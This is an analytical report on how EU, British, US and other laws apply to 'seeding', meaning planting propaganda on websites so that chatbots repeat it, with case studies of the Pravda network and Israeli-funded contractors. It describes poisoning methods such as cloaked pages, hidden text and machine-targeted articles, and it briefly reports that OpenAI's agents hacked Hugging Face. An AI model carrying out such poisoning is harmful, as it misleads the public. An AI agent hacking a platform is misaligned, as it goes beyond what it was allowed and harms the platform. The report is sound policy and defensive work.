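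A company that breaches the Act faces a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and periodic payments if it still does not comply. By the end of August 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the Act, including €550 million against the shopping site AliExpress, according to Search Engine Journal. To fine a company over a chatbot's false answers, the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess the risk properly or to take reasonable measures. A single false answer would not be enough, because a chatbot can make mistakes even if its provider has done both.

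### Pressure on lawful speech

Critics object that the Act lets the Commission, a political body, penalise companies for how they handle lawful speech. The Act does not define "civic discourse", and a company that fears a fine will remove too much, because the Commission is more likely to complain about Russian propaganda that stayed up than about a legitimate opinion that was removed. With chatbots the effect would be hard to see. Unlike the author of a deleted post, the publisher of a source that a model avoids may never find out, and users would see no sign of it.

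Defenders of the Act reply that it gives the Commission no power to order a company to remove lawful content because of a systemic risk. Freedom of expression is among the interests that Article 34 protects, so a provider would have to assess the risk of its chatbot suppressing one side of a debate. Defenders can also argue that nobody has a right to be quoted by a chatbot.

The reply is right about the text of the law, but it does not remove the incentive. Much depends on which measures the Commission asks for. A rule requiring models to detect when forty pages are copies of one TASS report concerns conduct and leaves every opinion available. Asking OpenAI to steer users away from criticism of military aid to Ukraine would be censorship, whatever the legal basis. Publishing the blocked domains and the reasons for blocking them would help outsiders tell the two kinds of measure apart, but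 neither Article 34 nor Article 35 expressly requires it.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) supported designating ChatGPT, but it concedes that people can reasonably doubt whether the Commission keeps politics out of its decisions, because the Commission is both the EU's executive and the only enforcer of the rules for the largest services. The article suggests that the EU consider independent oversight.

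### Opposition from the United States

The American government regards the Act as censorship and as discrimination against American companies. In December 2025 it banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the Act, from entering the country. It also banned the heads of several non-profits, including Clare Melford of GDI, whose tests of chatbots are the kind of evidence the Commission would need. As of February 2026 the government was preparing an investigation under Section 301, the trade law behind its tariffs on China, according to Verfassungsblog.

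The charge that the Act discriminates against American companies is not very convincing. The threshold depends on the number of users, not nationality, and the largest fine so far fell on a Chinese-owned company. Most designated services are American because most of the largest services are. The complaint that the Act exports European rules is stronger for chatbots than for social networks. OpenAI could block a website for European users only, but if it removed the Pravda network from its training data, the model would change for Americans too. Training a separate European model would avoid this but would be expensive. The Act does not require OpenAI to remove the data.

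Economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel argue that smaller fines would gain the EU nothing, because the United States could treat a fine of any size as a pretext for retaliation. This is a good argument against reducing fines but a weaker one against delay, since a case that the Commission never opens provides no pretext.

### Slow enforcement

Verfassungsblog estimates that investigations under the Act typically take 18 to 24 months. But the Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and needed more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding.

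The closest precedent for foreign interference, the case of TikTok and Romania's presidential election, has moved even more slowly. After the first round in November 2024, the Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots on TikTok. Romania's constitutional court annulled the result, and the Commission opened an investigation into the company. Almost two years later the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). Enforcement on other subjects has been faster. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. In November the Commission reached a preliminary finding about the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations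 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

Supporters of the Act answer that much of its effect comes before any decision. The Commission can demand documents from OpenAI as soon as the duties apply, accept binding commitments, and order interim measures in urgent cases. Companies also change their products to avoid an investigation. That is plausible, but the Romanian case is discouraging because TikTok was already under these duties during the election. Any fine for answers ChatGPT gives in the spring of 2027 would probably come at least a year after the new French president takes office.

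## Duties of model developers under the EU AI Act

The Digital Services Act applies to the company that runs a chatbot, but how far it covers the model's training text is doubtful. The company that trains the model has separate duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which Bentzen lists first among the laws relevant to information manipulation with generative AI. Three parts of the AI Act could apply to seeding: a ban on manipulative AI, a duty to resist data poisoning, and a group of duties for the most powerful models.

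### What applies in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, before much of it had taken effect. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. It did not postpone the ban on manipulative practices or the duties of model developers, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

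| Provision | Who must comply | Applies from | Highest fine (the larger amount) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a): manipulative AI | Anyone who supplies or professionally uses an AI system | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 15: data poisoning | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | €15 million or 3% |
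| Article 53: documentation and training-data summary | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 55: systemic risk | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the rules for models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The July amendments also made the office the sole enforcer of the Act for chatbots that run on their maker's own model, and for any AI system that the Commission has designated as a very large search engine. It supervises ChatGPT on both grounds. National authorities supervise most other chatbots, which could include Microsoft's Copilot where it runs on OpenAI's models. Many of these authorities were not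 ready, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing on the EU market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

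The ban covers providers and deployers of AI systems, and the operator of a seeding campaign is neither. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". TigerWeb does neither when it publishes web pages that an AI company's software later collects. It has no authority over the chatbot, and hiding instructions to the model in a page would not give it any.

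An operator who writes propaganda with AI is a deployer under the Act, which applies to deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output. The Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank that the EU accuses of making deepfake videos, could therefore breach the Act's rule that deployers must label deepfakes. It would have no duty under the Act if it only planted articles for chatbots to find.

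OpenAI, the developer, places ChatGPT on the EU market, so it meets the first condition. It is less clear whether ChatGPT deploys a deceptive technique when it repeats a planted claim. The Commission issued guidelines on the ban in February 2025, but they do not bind the courts (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines treat presenting false information as deceptive if the objective or effect is to deceive people and influence their behaviour. Taken alone, this would cover a chatbot that tells users Zelenskyy banned Truth Social.

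According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines also make an exception to the ban for a chatbot that misleads people through hallucination (making things up), if its provider has warned users that this can happen. A planted claim is not a hallucination, since the model repeats something it found or learned. But it would be odd to punish a company when its model repeats someone else's falsehood and excuse it when the model invents one.

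OpenAI could not rely solely on its lack of intent. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban can apply without an intention to manipulate, unless the result is incidental and the company has taken appropriate preventive measures. According to the Act's preamble, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause lies outside the system and the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it. Seeding may have been unforeseeable in 2022, but an AI company can hardly claim so since VIGINUM, NewsGuard and others published reports on the Pravda network. Its defence depends on what it did after reading them.

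The conditions on decisions and harm are much harder to meet. A false answer that makes a user think less of Zelenskyy does not necessarily lead to a decision. Staying at home because a chatbot gave the wrong polling day is a decision, but the guidelines sort harm into physical, psychological and financial, and a lost vote is none of these. The preamble introduces its examples of harm with "in particular", so a court could add to them. The Future of Privacy Forum is sceptical in a related case, observing that political targeting could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. False evacuation instructions in wartime would meet both conditions.

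The ban therefore fits a developer who deliberately slants a model better than one whose model has picked up propaganda. If a company trained a chatbot to favour the Kremlin's view, as John Mark Dougan urged Russian officials to do, and sold it in the EU as neutral, its purpose would be plain, but a regulator would still have to prove the harm.

From 2 December 2026, the July amendments ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. A provider that never intended such images still breaches the ban if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The same test would suit a chatbot that repeats the same Pravda story whenever anyone asks, but it is far easier to apply to images, because an official can recognise a forbidden image without having to check whether a claim about events in Ukraine is true.

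### Data poisoning and high-risk systems

Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk AI systems resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the article describes as attacks that try to manipulate the training data.

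Seeding aimed at training data can meet this description. An attempt is enough, so nobody has to show that the model changed, and the operator does not need to break into a computer. The text concerns authority to alter the system, which a website owner does not have, although an AI company might argue that he needs no authorisation to publish on his own site. Accepting that argument would exclude the easiest way to poison a model that learns from the open web.

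The word "attack" implies intent. The Social Design Agency's plan to influence chatbots would meet that requirement, while the Pravda network's purpose remains disputed. Publishing Chinese state newspapers for domestic readers is not an attack, even though those newspapers have probably changed models' answers more. Article 10 fits their case better. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for certain biases, including those likely to harm fundamental rights.

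Article 15 fits retrieval less well. A page that a chatbot reads during a web search is an input, not training data. Article 15 also covers inputs designed to make a model err, but a model that accurately summarises a false page has arguably made no mistake of its own.

Developers would find it difficult to comply even where the duty applies, because propaganda looks like ordinary text. Graf and colleagues found that using a model to rewrite training pages, a common way to clean them, removed crude attacks but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

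A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. The Act limits that category to AI used as a safety component in certain products and to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Annex III also lists systems intended to influence how people vote. The provider's stated purpose determines whether a system falls under that entry, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT for influencing votes. A chatbot that a political party builds to win over voters would probably be high-risk.

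The duty would matter more if asylum officials used a chatbot to summarise conditions in a Ukrainian district. If few good sources covered the district, the model might repeat a pro-Russian account of it as safe and calm. Annex III covers AI that helps authorities examine asylum claims, so whoever adapted the general chatbot for this use would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the July amendments, the original developer must tell the new provider about known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

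None of this can help an applicant in December 2026, because Article 15 will not apply to such systems until December 2027. Public authorities whose systems are already in use by then will have until August 2030 to comply.

### Propaganda as a systemic risk

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as the training of the largest chatbot models generally does. Systemic risk has a narrower meaning here than in the Digital Services Act. It means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on public security, fundamental rights or society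 as a whole.

Developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must evaluate those models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way. Its safety chapter requires signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and *harmful manipulation*. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion,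 deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

Planting propaganda for chatbots appears to match the Code's description of harmful manipulation, since the operator wants to distort the beliefs of a large population by deception. But the Code is concerned with what a model adds to a manipulator's abilities. A developer would typically test whether a long conversation with its model changes people's minds more than a leaflet does. An unpersuasive model could pass this test and still repeat the story about Truth Social. A poor result would not show whether the training data contained propaganda.

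A developer can also argue that seeding is not specific to advanced models. Older and smaller models repeat planted claims too, and in experiments by Graf's group the largest model kept the smallest share of the planted bias after further training. On a strict reading of the Act's definition, seeding is therefore not a systemic risk.

The other view is based on reach, because a claim in one widely used model can spread to thousands of products that companies build on it. The Act's preamble lists false content and harm to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. The Code also requires signatories to look for risks beyond the four it specifies, and it lists a model's tendency to produce misinformation among the sources of risk they should consider.

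The second view is more convincing as a reason to investigate. A developer should have to find out whether its model repeats known propaganda with web search switched off, in languages where good sources are scarce. Testing the model on a few hundred questions from published fact-checks would cost very little. If false answers were rare and scattered, the developer could fairly conclude that the risk is not systemic and that it need not clean its training data to address it.

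### Incidents and security breaches

A developer that finds Pravda articles in its training data would probably not have to report them as a serious incident. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot that misdirects voters could cause such a breach. But the voting rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights concern European and municipal elections, so this argument would be weak for the French presidential election of 2027.

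It is less clear whether seeding triggers the cybersecurity duty. Article 55 does not mention data poisoning, whereas Article 15 does. The preamble explains the duty in terms of leaks, theft, unauthorised access and cyberattacks. Someone who puts an article on the open web does not steal anything or gain unauthorised access, and the developer's own crawler fetches the page.

However, a different passage of the preamble classes data poisoning as a form of cyberattack, so a regulator could argue that defending a model against cyberattacks includes defending its training data. The argument works for a backdoor, which gives the attacker some control over the model, but ordinary propaganda gives no such control. The model learns from text, as its developer built it to do, and the text is bad. This problem fits naturally under the duty to assess and reduce risks, which would still apply if nobody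 had intended the propaganda to reach a model.

### What developers must disclose about their data

Article 53 could do more to expose propaganda in training data, although legislators wrote the relevant part mainly for copyright holders. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. If the developer crawled the web itself, the summary must list the top 10 percent of the domains it crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer.

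Most websites are small, so a Pravda domain with tens of thousands of collected articles should rank well inside the top tenth of domains by size. Anyone could search the published list for the Pravda domains that VIGINUM and CheckFirst have identified. A match would show only that the developer collected the pages.

A developer that uses a public dataset generally has only to name it in the training-data summary, so the summary would not show propaganda that arrives through Common Crawl, where DFRLab found many of the network's articles. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

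The AI Office can learn more than the public because developers must also keep technical documentation that describes where their data came from, how they filtered it and how they detect unsuitable sources. An official could request this documentation and check whether a developer excludes any known propaganda networks. The check would require no theory about manipulation, and it would show whether the developer had considered the problem.

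### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

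Starting with such cases is reasonable given the office's resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Uuk also describes an open letter in which several organisations complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

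Outsiders can raise seeding with the office. Anyone may complain to it about a chatbot that it alone supervises, and if a national authority sends it a reasoned request, the office must say within four months whether it will act. The strongest complaint would contain repeated tests of one chatbot with search switched off, since the amendments direct regulators to the Digital Services Act first when an AI system is itself a designated search engine. The office may use the figures that OpenAI supplies under that law to enforce the AI Act only if OpenAI agrees.

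## Foreign-interference offences and foreign-agent registers

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act impose duties on companies that usually have no dealings with the propagandist, while national laws against foreign interference apply to the people who do a foreign state's work. Some of these laws create offences that punish deceptive, covert or coercive conduct with long prison terms. Others create registers on which people working for a foreign government must declare that work, after which they are free to argue the government's case. A contractor can therefore publish hundreds of pages to change chatbots' answers and comply with American law by filing the right forms. Clock Tower X, an Ohio company that works for Israel, has filed such forms since September 2025.

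### The British offence, element by element

Section 13 of Britain's *National Security Act 2023*, in force since 20 December 2023, makes foreign interference a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A person commits the offence by engaging in prohibited conduct linked to a foreign power, either intending the conduct to have an "interference effect" or being reckless as to whether it will.

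Prohibited conduct means committing a crime, coercing someone or making a misrepresentation. The *National Security Act 2023* defines coercion broadly enough to include damaging a person's reputation and "spiritual injury", but an operator who publishes web pages normally threatens nobody. Seeding is therefore covered only if it involves misrepresentation. Under section 15 of the Act, a misrepresentation is something that a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a way that matters to the intended effect, and the person making it must know or intend this. It can be about the speaker's identity, and it can consist of true information presented misleadingly.

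The operator of the Pravda network uses a script to copy thousands of articles a day and may not know that a particular one is false. He does know that his sites have a false identity, so a prosecutor would do better to rely on that than on the claim about Zelenskyy and Truth Social.

The link to a foreign power exists if a person acts for that power, for instance on its instructions or with its money, and knows or ought to know it. Intending to benefit a foreign power is also enough. The link is much easier to prove than state responsibility under international law. Even a web developer who ran the Pravda network at his own expense to help Russia would meet this condition.

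The Act's list of interference effects includes interfering with how people take part in elections or make political decisions, and harming the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The offence can be committed even if the effect never occurs. Planting a false polling date would clearly qualify. A story meant to reduce support for military aid is less clear, because ordinary persuasion also changes political decisions. The Home Office's *National Security Act Factsheet* (2023) lists disinformation among the threats that prompted the law, which suggests that ministers wanted the offence to cover such stories, though a court would give more weight to the Act's wording.

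### A falsehood that a machine reads first

English lawyers long doubted that a machine could be deceived, because deceiving means making a mind believe something false. The Fraud Act 2006 settled the question for fraud by providing that a false statement submitted to an automated system counts as a false representation even if no human is involved. Section 15 of the National Security Act 2023 has no such clause, so a defendant could argue that Parliament chose not to cover false statements made to machines.

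This argument would not help the operators of most seeded pages. The Act does not require that the misrepresentation be addressed to anyone in particular, or that anyone believe it. A page on the open web is addressed to everyone who can open it, even if almost all its visitors are crawlers.

The argument is stronger when a page contains hidden text or when an operator shows crawlers a different version from the one people see. A prosecutor would then have to argue that the operator addressed the chatbot's users and used the model to deliver the message, much as a caller uses a recording. English law treats someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as the main offender, and software is easier than a person to regard as a tool. But the model rewrites what it reads, so if it turned an ambiguous page into a false answer, the operator would be guilty only if he intended or foresaw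 the misleading result.

Accurate material published under a false identity raises another problem. Suppose a ministry invents a research institute and publishes accurate but one-sided figures in its name, and a chatbot repeats them without mentioning the institute. Because the user never sees the false identity, a prosecutor who wanted to show that it mattered would need evidence that it helped get the figures into the answer, for example because the search engine ranked a research institute above a government website. Only the AI company or its search supplier is likely to have that evidence.

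Proving intent to influence people through a model is conceptually simpler. An operator who wants chatbots to mislead voters intends an effect on voters, and section 13 does not require him to reach them directly. The Social Design Agency's leaked plan to reach readers through chatbots would be strong evidence of such intent. An operator who only wanted to impress a client could still be reckless if he knew that chatbots were repeating his pages to the public and unreasonably carried on. Operators have almost certainly seen the press coverage of this since 2025.

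### France, Australia, Canada and Singapore

France's law of 25 July 2024 on foreign interference lets courts impose longer sentences for existing offences against people or property if the offender acted to serve a foreign power or an organisation under foreign control. The longer sentences would apply to seeding web pages for AI systems only if that were already such an offence. French law punishes fraudulently introducing data into a computer system, but that offence fits badly when the AI company's own crawler fetches the page. The 2024 law's power to freeze assets fits better, since it covers acts on behalf of a foreign power that harm the nation's fundamental interests, including by communicating false information.

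Under the 2018 amendments to Australia's Criminal Code, a person who acts for a foreign principal and intends to influence a political process commits an offence if any part of the conduct is secret or deceptive. The maximum sentence is 20 years. An anonymous website that published only accurate articles could therefore break Australian law if a foreign government secretly funded it, while a British prosecutor would still have to identify something misleading.

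Canada's 2024 law covers an unusually wide range of political activity. It punishes, with up to life imprisonment, surreptitious or deceptive conduct that is meant to influence a political process and is done at the direction of a foreign entity or in association with one. Political processes include party nomination contests, in which members choose candidates. Few journalists cover these contests, so they are natural data voids, where a handful of planted pages could supply most of what a chatbot finds about a would-be candidate.

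Singapore relies heavily on prevention. Under the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021, the home affairs minister can order online services to block content or accounts without a conviction. The government first used this power in July 2024, when it ordered five social media services to block 95 accounts linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. A similar order could block a seeded website in Singapore and so keep it out of some chatbots' searches, but it would not remove the site's content from models already trained on it.

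### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes the section 13 foreign interference offence a priority offence, which online services must actively guard against. They have to assess the risk that users will come across such content and take proportionate measures to reduce it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

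The Act applies mainly to search services and services on which users share content. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that a generative AI tool is a search service if it searches more than one website or database. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini therefore qualify when they search the web. Grok's public replies on X fall under the duties for social networks. A chatbot that answers only its own user, and only from what it learned in training, can fall outside both categories. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots, which would close this gap.

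A covered company must still decide which pages are illegal. The test is whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones. This is easier than proving a crime in court, but an AI company cannot infer a link to Russia or an intention to mislead from an article about biological laboratories. In practice the company would depend on someone else's attribution, such as VIGINUM's.

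The chatbot's own answer is even less likely to be illegal content. When an automated tool produces material, the Act considers the state of mind of whoever controls the tool. A chatbot's controller would normally be the AI company, which has no wish to interfere in British politics. The duty therefore works best as a reason to keep attributed networks out of search results, and would do little about propaganda in training data.

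### The American and British registers

The United States has no general offence of foreign interference. Its main law in this area is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938, which applies to people who carry out political activities, public relations or certain other work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a government. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming an agent, disclose their contracts and payments, and file copies of the material they distribute. That material must carry a conspicuous label naming the agent and the principal. A wilful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison.

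FARA's wording covers seeding well. The registration form defines political activity as anything a person believes will, or intends to, "in any way influence" the American public or officials on policy. This definition applies regardless of whether the influence passes through a newspaper or a chatbot, whether the material is true, or whether anyone changes their mind.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme (FIRS), which began on 1 July 2025, has two tiers. Under the first, anyone who agrees with a foreign power to carry out political influence activities in Britain at its direction must register within 28 days. The enhanced tier covers almost any activity in Britain directed by states that ministers have named, initially Russia and Iran. Failing to register is punishable by up to two years in prison, or five under the enhanced tier.

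Unlike FARA, the basic tier does not normally apply to a public communication if it is reasonably clear from the communication itself that a foreign power is behind it. A prominent notice on a website could therefore remove the need to register. It is uncertain how this would work for seeding, because the communication could be either the web page, which carries the notice, or the chatbot's answer that the contractor was paid to produce, which usually does not.

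### What Clock Tower X promised Israel

Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 election campaign, owns Clock Tower X. The company drafted its contract on 27 August 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign-policy magazine. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) dates the signature to 8 September and the FARA registration to 18 September, the last day of the ten-day limit. Clock Tower X's direct client, Havas Media Germany, was part of a French advertising group and was working for the Israeli government. The contract's stated purpose was a nationwide campaign against antisemitism.

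One clause of the contract promises "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the name of OpenAI's models, but Parscale told the Washington Examiner (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war*) that the work also targeted other chatbots, such as Claude. The contract does not specify how many chatbot answers the work should change, and its measurable targets are for ordinary advertising. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) lists at least 100 pieces of original content and 5,000 variants a month, and 50 million paid views. Four-fifths of the content had to suit young users of services such as TikTok.

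The first contract was worth $6 million, at $1.5 million a month until the end of 2025. Poulson reports in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* that a filing of 26 December raised the figure to $9 million. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a further agreement for seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, totalling $31.5 million.

Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the total at $46.5 million, the sum of all three amounts. This assumes that the $9 million was in addition to the original $6 million. If the December filing only raised the first contract to $9 million, the total would be $40.5 million. Either way, describing the whole amount as money for training chatbots is misleading, because the campaign also paid for online advertisements and text messages. The June agreement describes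 every payment as "Digital Advertising" and does not mention AI, and the filings do not show what the chatbot work cost.

The company built a group of websites with names such as Fact Signal, Justorium and Paxpoint. The Washington Examiner counted 11 of them, each with its own supposed speciality, from trade to law. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how Market Brew, a search-technology company in which Parscale's firm invests, prepared the content. Its staff built an imitation AI platform and found that it most often picked up pages with solid sources, a factual tone and tight organisation. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, said that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that publishers can make their information easier to retrieve.

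This is probably the clearest public account of seeding by someone who does it for a living. Much of the method is writing orderly articles that cite sources. The resulting pages are hard to distinguish from good ones, so an AI company cannot rely on a spam filter to catch them.

There is less evidence that the campaign changed any answers. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but gave no data. Axios asked ChatGPT a question in the language of one of the sites, and it cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either. But in July 2026, Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. It answered "Yes", and its top source was Allyvia, a Clock Tower X site. Microsoft's Copilot also cited the company's websites.

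Drop Site's question shows that the pages could get into an answer, but not that they determined it. Perplexity might have answered yes anyway, since many American officials and institutions hold that view. Nobody has published results from asking the same questions with Clock Tower X's sites removed.

Some of the material has also entered Common Crawl, a public web archive. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) reports that seven Clock Tower X sites appeared 294 times in the archive's July index. By comparison, the archive contains roughly 40,000 English-language articles from the Pravda network.

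### A think tank with no named researchers

The other well-documented Israeli contract went to Piro, a New York media company that sells a service called AI Story Optimization. The Jerusalem Post found two work orders in Piro's filings, again through Havas: $900,000 for a digital storytelling project and $100,000 for "fact-based" content. Piro's registration covers the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, whose website published 124 reports with a total of more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August 2026. The filings do not show how much of the money went to the institute.

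The site is written much more exclusively for machines than Parscale's. Most titles are questions people might ask a chatbot, such as "Is Israel committing war crimes in Gaza?" 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found a file on the site that helps language models read it, and a detection tool classified three sample articles as entirely machine-written. Such tools make mistakes, but 73 long reports in two days would be hard to explain otherwise.

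The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026), which Piro filed with the Justice Department, opens by stating that no court has entered a verdict and that there have been no trials or convictions. It goes on to mention the International Criminal Court, whose judges have issued arrest warrants. The opening is accurate, but a chatbot that repeated only those lines would leave readers thinking that little had happened. A prosecutor under a law like Britain's would need to show that the selection was knowingly misleading, which is hard when the rest of the record is on the same page.

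The institute's description of itself is more legally vulnerable. Porath (2026) reports in *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* that the site originally claimed to have no outside funding. The institute now states that it is government-funded, names Piro on every page, and does not describe itself as independent. If a similar site addressed British readers, the original claim would be a clear misrepresentation of identity, but the current notice would be a good defence.

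Some chatbots cited Hanover when the site was only weeks old. ChatGPT cited it in answers to neutral questions from Politico, and the Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on it when asked whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world. Claude and Gemini did not cite it, and Grok gave no sources. Thousands of articles cover the subject, so it is hardly a data void, but few other pages have a title that matches the user's question so exactly.

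### Four cases

The British and American laws give different results depending on who does the seeding. Clock Tower X and Piro address Americans, so the British results below assume a similar campaign aimed at people in Britain.

| Who seeds the material | British interference offence | American register (FARA) | British register (FIRS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous foreign website network, such as Pravda | Fits on paper, through the false identity and the intent to benefit Russia | Does not apply unless someone acts for it in the United States | Applies only if a foreign power directs activity in Britain |
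| Registered contractor, such as Clock Tower X | Weak case if the label is honest and visible | Applies, and the contractor complies by filing and labelling | Possibly unnecessary if the source is clear |
| Open state broadcaster, such as RT | Only for knowing falsehoods | Applies to its agents in the United States | Usually does not apply to output under its own name |
| Marketing firm that a ministry pays to improve AI answers | Applies if the firm knowingly hides its client to mislead people | Applies, even if the firm only gives advice | Applies unless the published material makes the client clear |

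The anonymous network is the most deceptive of the four and the hardest to reach. Its operator could commit the British offence from abroad but would be safe while he stayed there. FARA is also limited to activity within the United States, so TigerWeb, working in Simferopol, has no duty to register merely because Americans or their chatbots read its pages.

Broadcasters that operate openly usually break no interference law, although their influence may be larger than that of covert operations. RT's American production company registered under FARA in 2017. In 2020 the Justice Department told AJ+, a video channel of Qatar's broadcaster Al Jazeera, to register too, but Al Jazeera resisted. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American site, found that Al Jazeera was one of the two top sources for several chatbots on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Part of its evidence is the chatbots'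 own output about which sources they use, which is unreliable, but a large newsroom with many reporters in the region would naturally appear often. Publishing news under one's own name is not interference, whoever funds it, and this also applies to the Chinese state media that have probably changed models' answers in Chinese.

FARA's age is an advantage in the marketing firm's case. The Act covers public-relations advisers as well as publishers, so a firm that only told a ministry how to word its pages for ChatGPT would normally have to register. A company that sells the same software to everyone would probably not, because it does not act on the ministry's behalf. Subcontractors who know the client and adapt the product fall between these two cases. A digital strategist on Piro's Israeli account registered individually for work that carried a $50,000 fee.

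A firm that works on other people's websites would be harder to supervise. Piro advertises that it maps Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and forums by how much they shape what AI systems say about a client. If a firm posted there for a foreign government, FARA would require a label on the posts, but an official would have to notice that the posts were connected before enforcing the requirement.

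### Why the label rarely reaches the user

Clock Tower X complies with FARA by placing a notice at the foot of its pages. An Allyvia article that it filed in February 2026 ends with a statement that the company distributes the article for the State of Israel. People who scroll down the page can read the notice, but a chatbot's user usually sees only a few sentences in the chatbot's words and perhaps a link.

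The notice can disappear at several points. Software that retrieves a page often extracts the main text and drops the menus and footer, or passes only the most relevant paragraph to the model. Even a model that receives the notice may leave it out of a short answer. In training, the article and its footer become two of billions of passages, and the model can later reproduce the argument without the notice. FARA cannot prevent this because it imposes duties on the agent, and an AI company that happens to use the agent's pages is not an agent.

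The label does sometimes work. Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, another Clock Tower X site. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, while Perplexity and Copilot did not. The test was favourable because the question named the site. When The Guardian's source, a researcher, raised Hanover's disclosure with Perplexity, the chatbot replied that users could visit the site and judge it for themselves, although its answers are meant to save them that visit.

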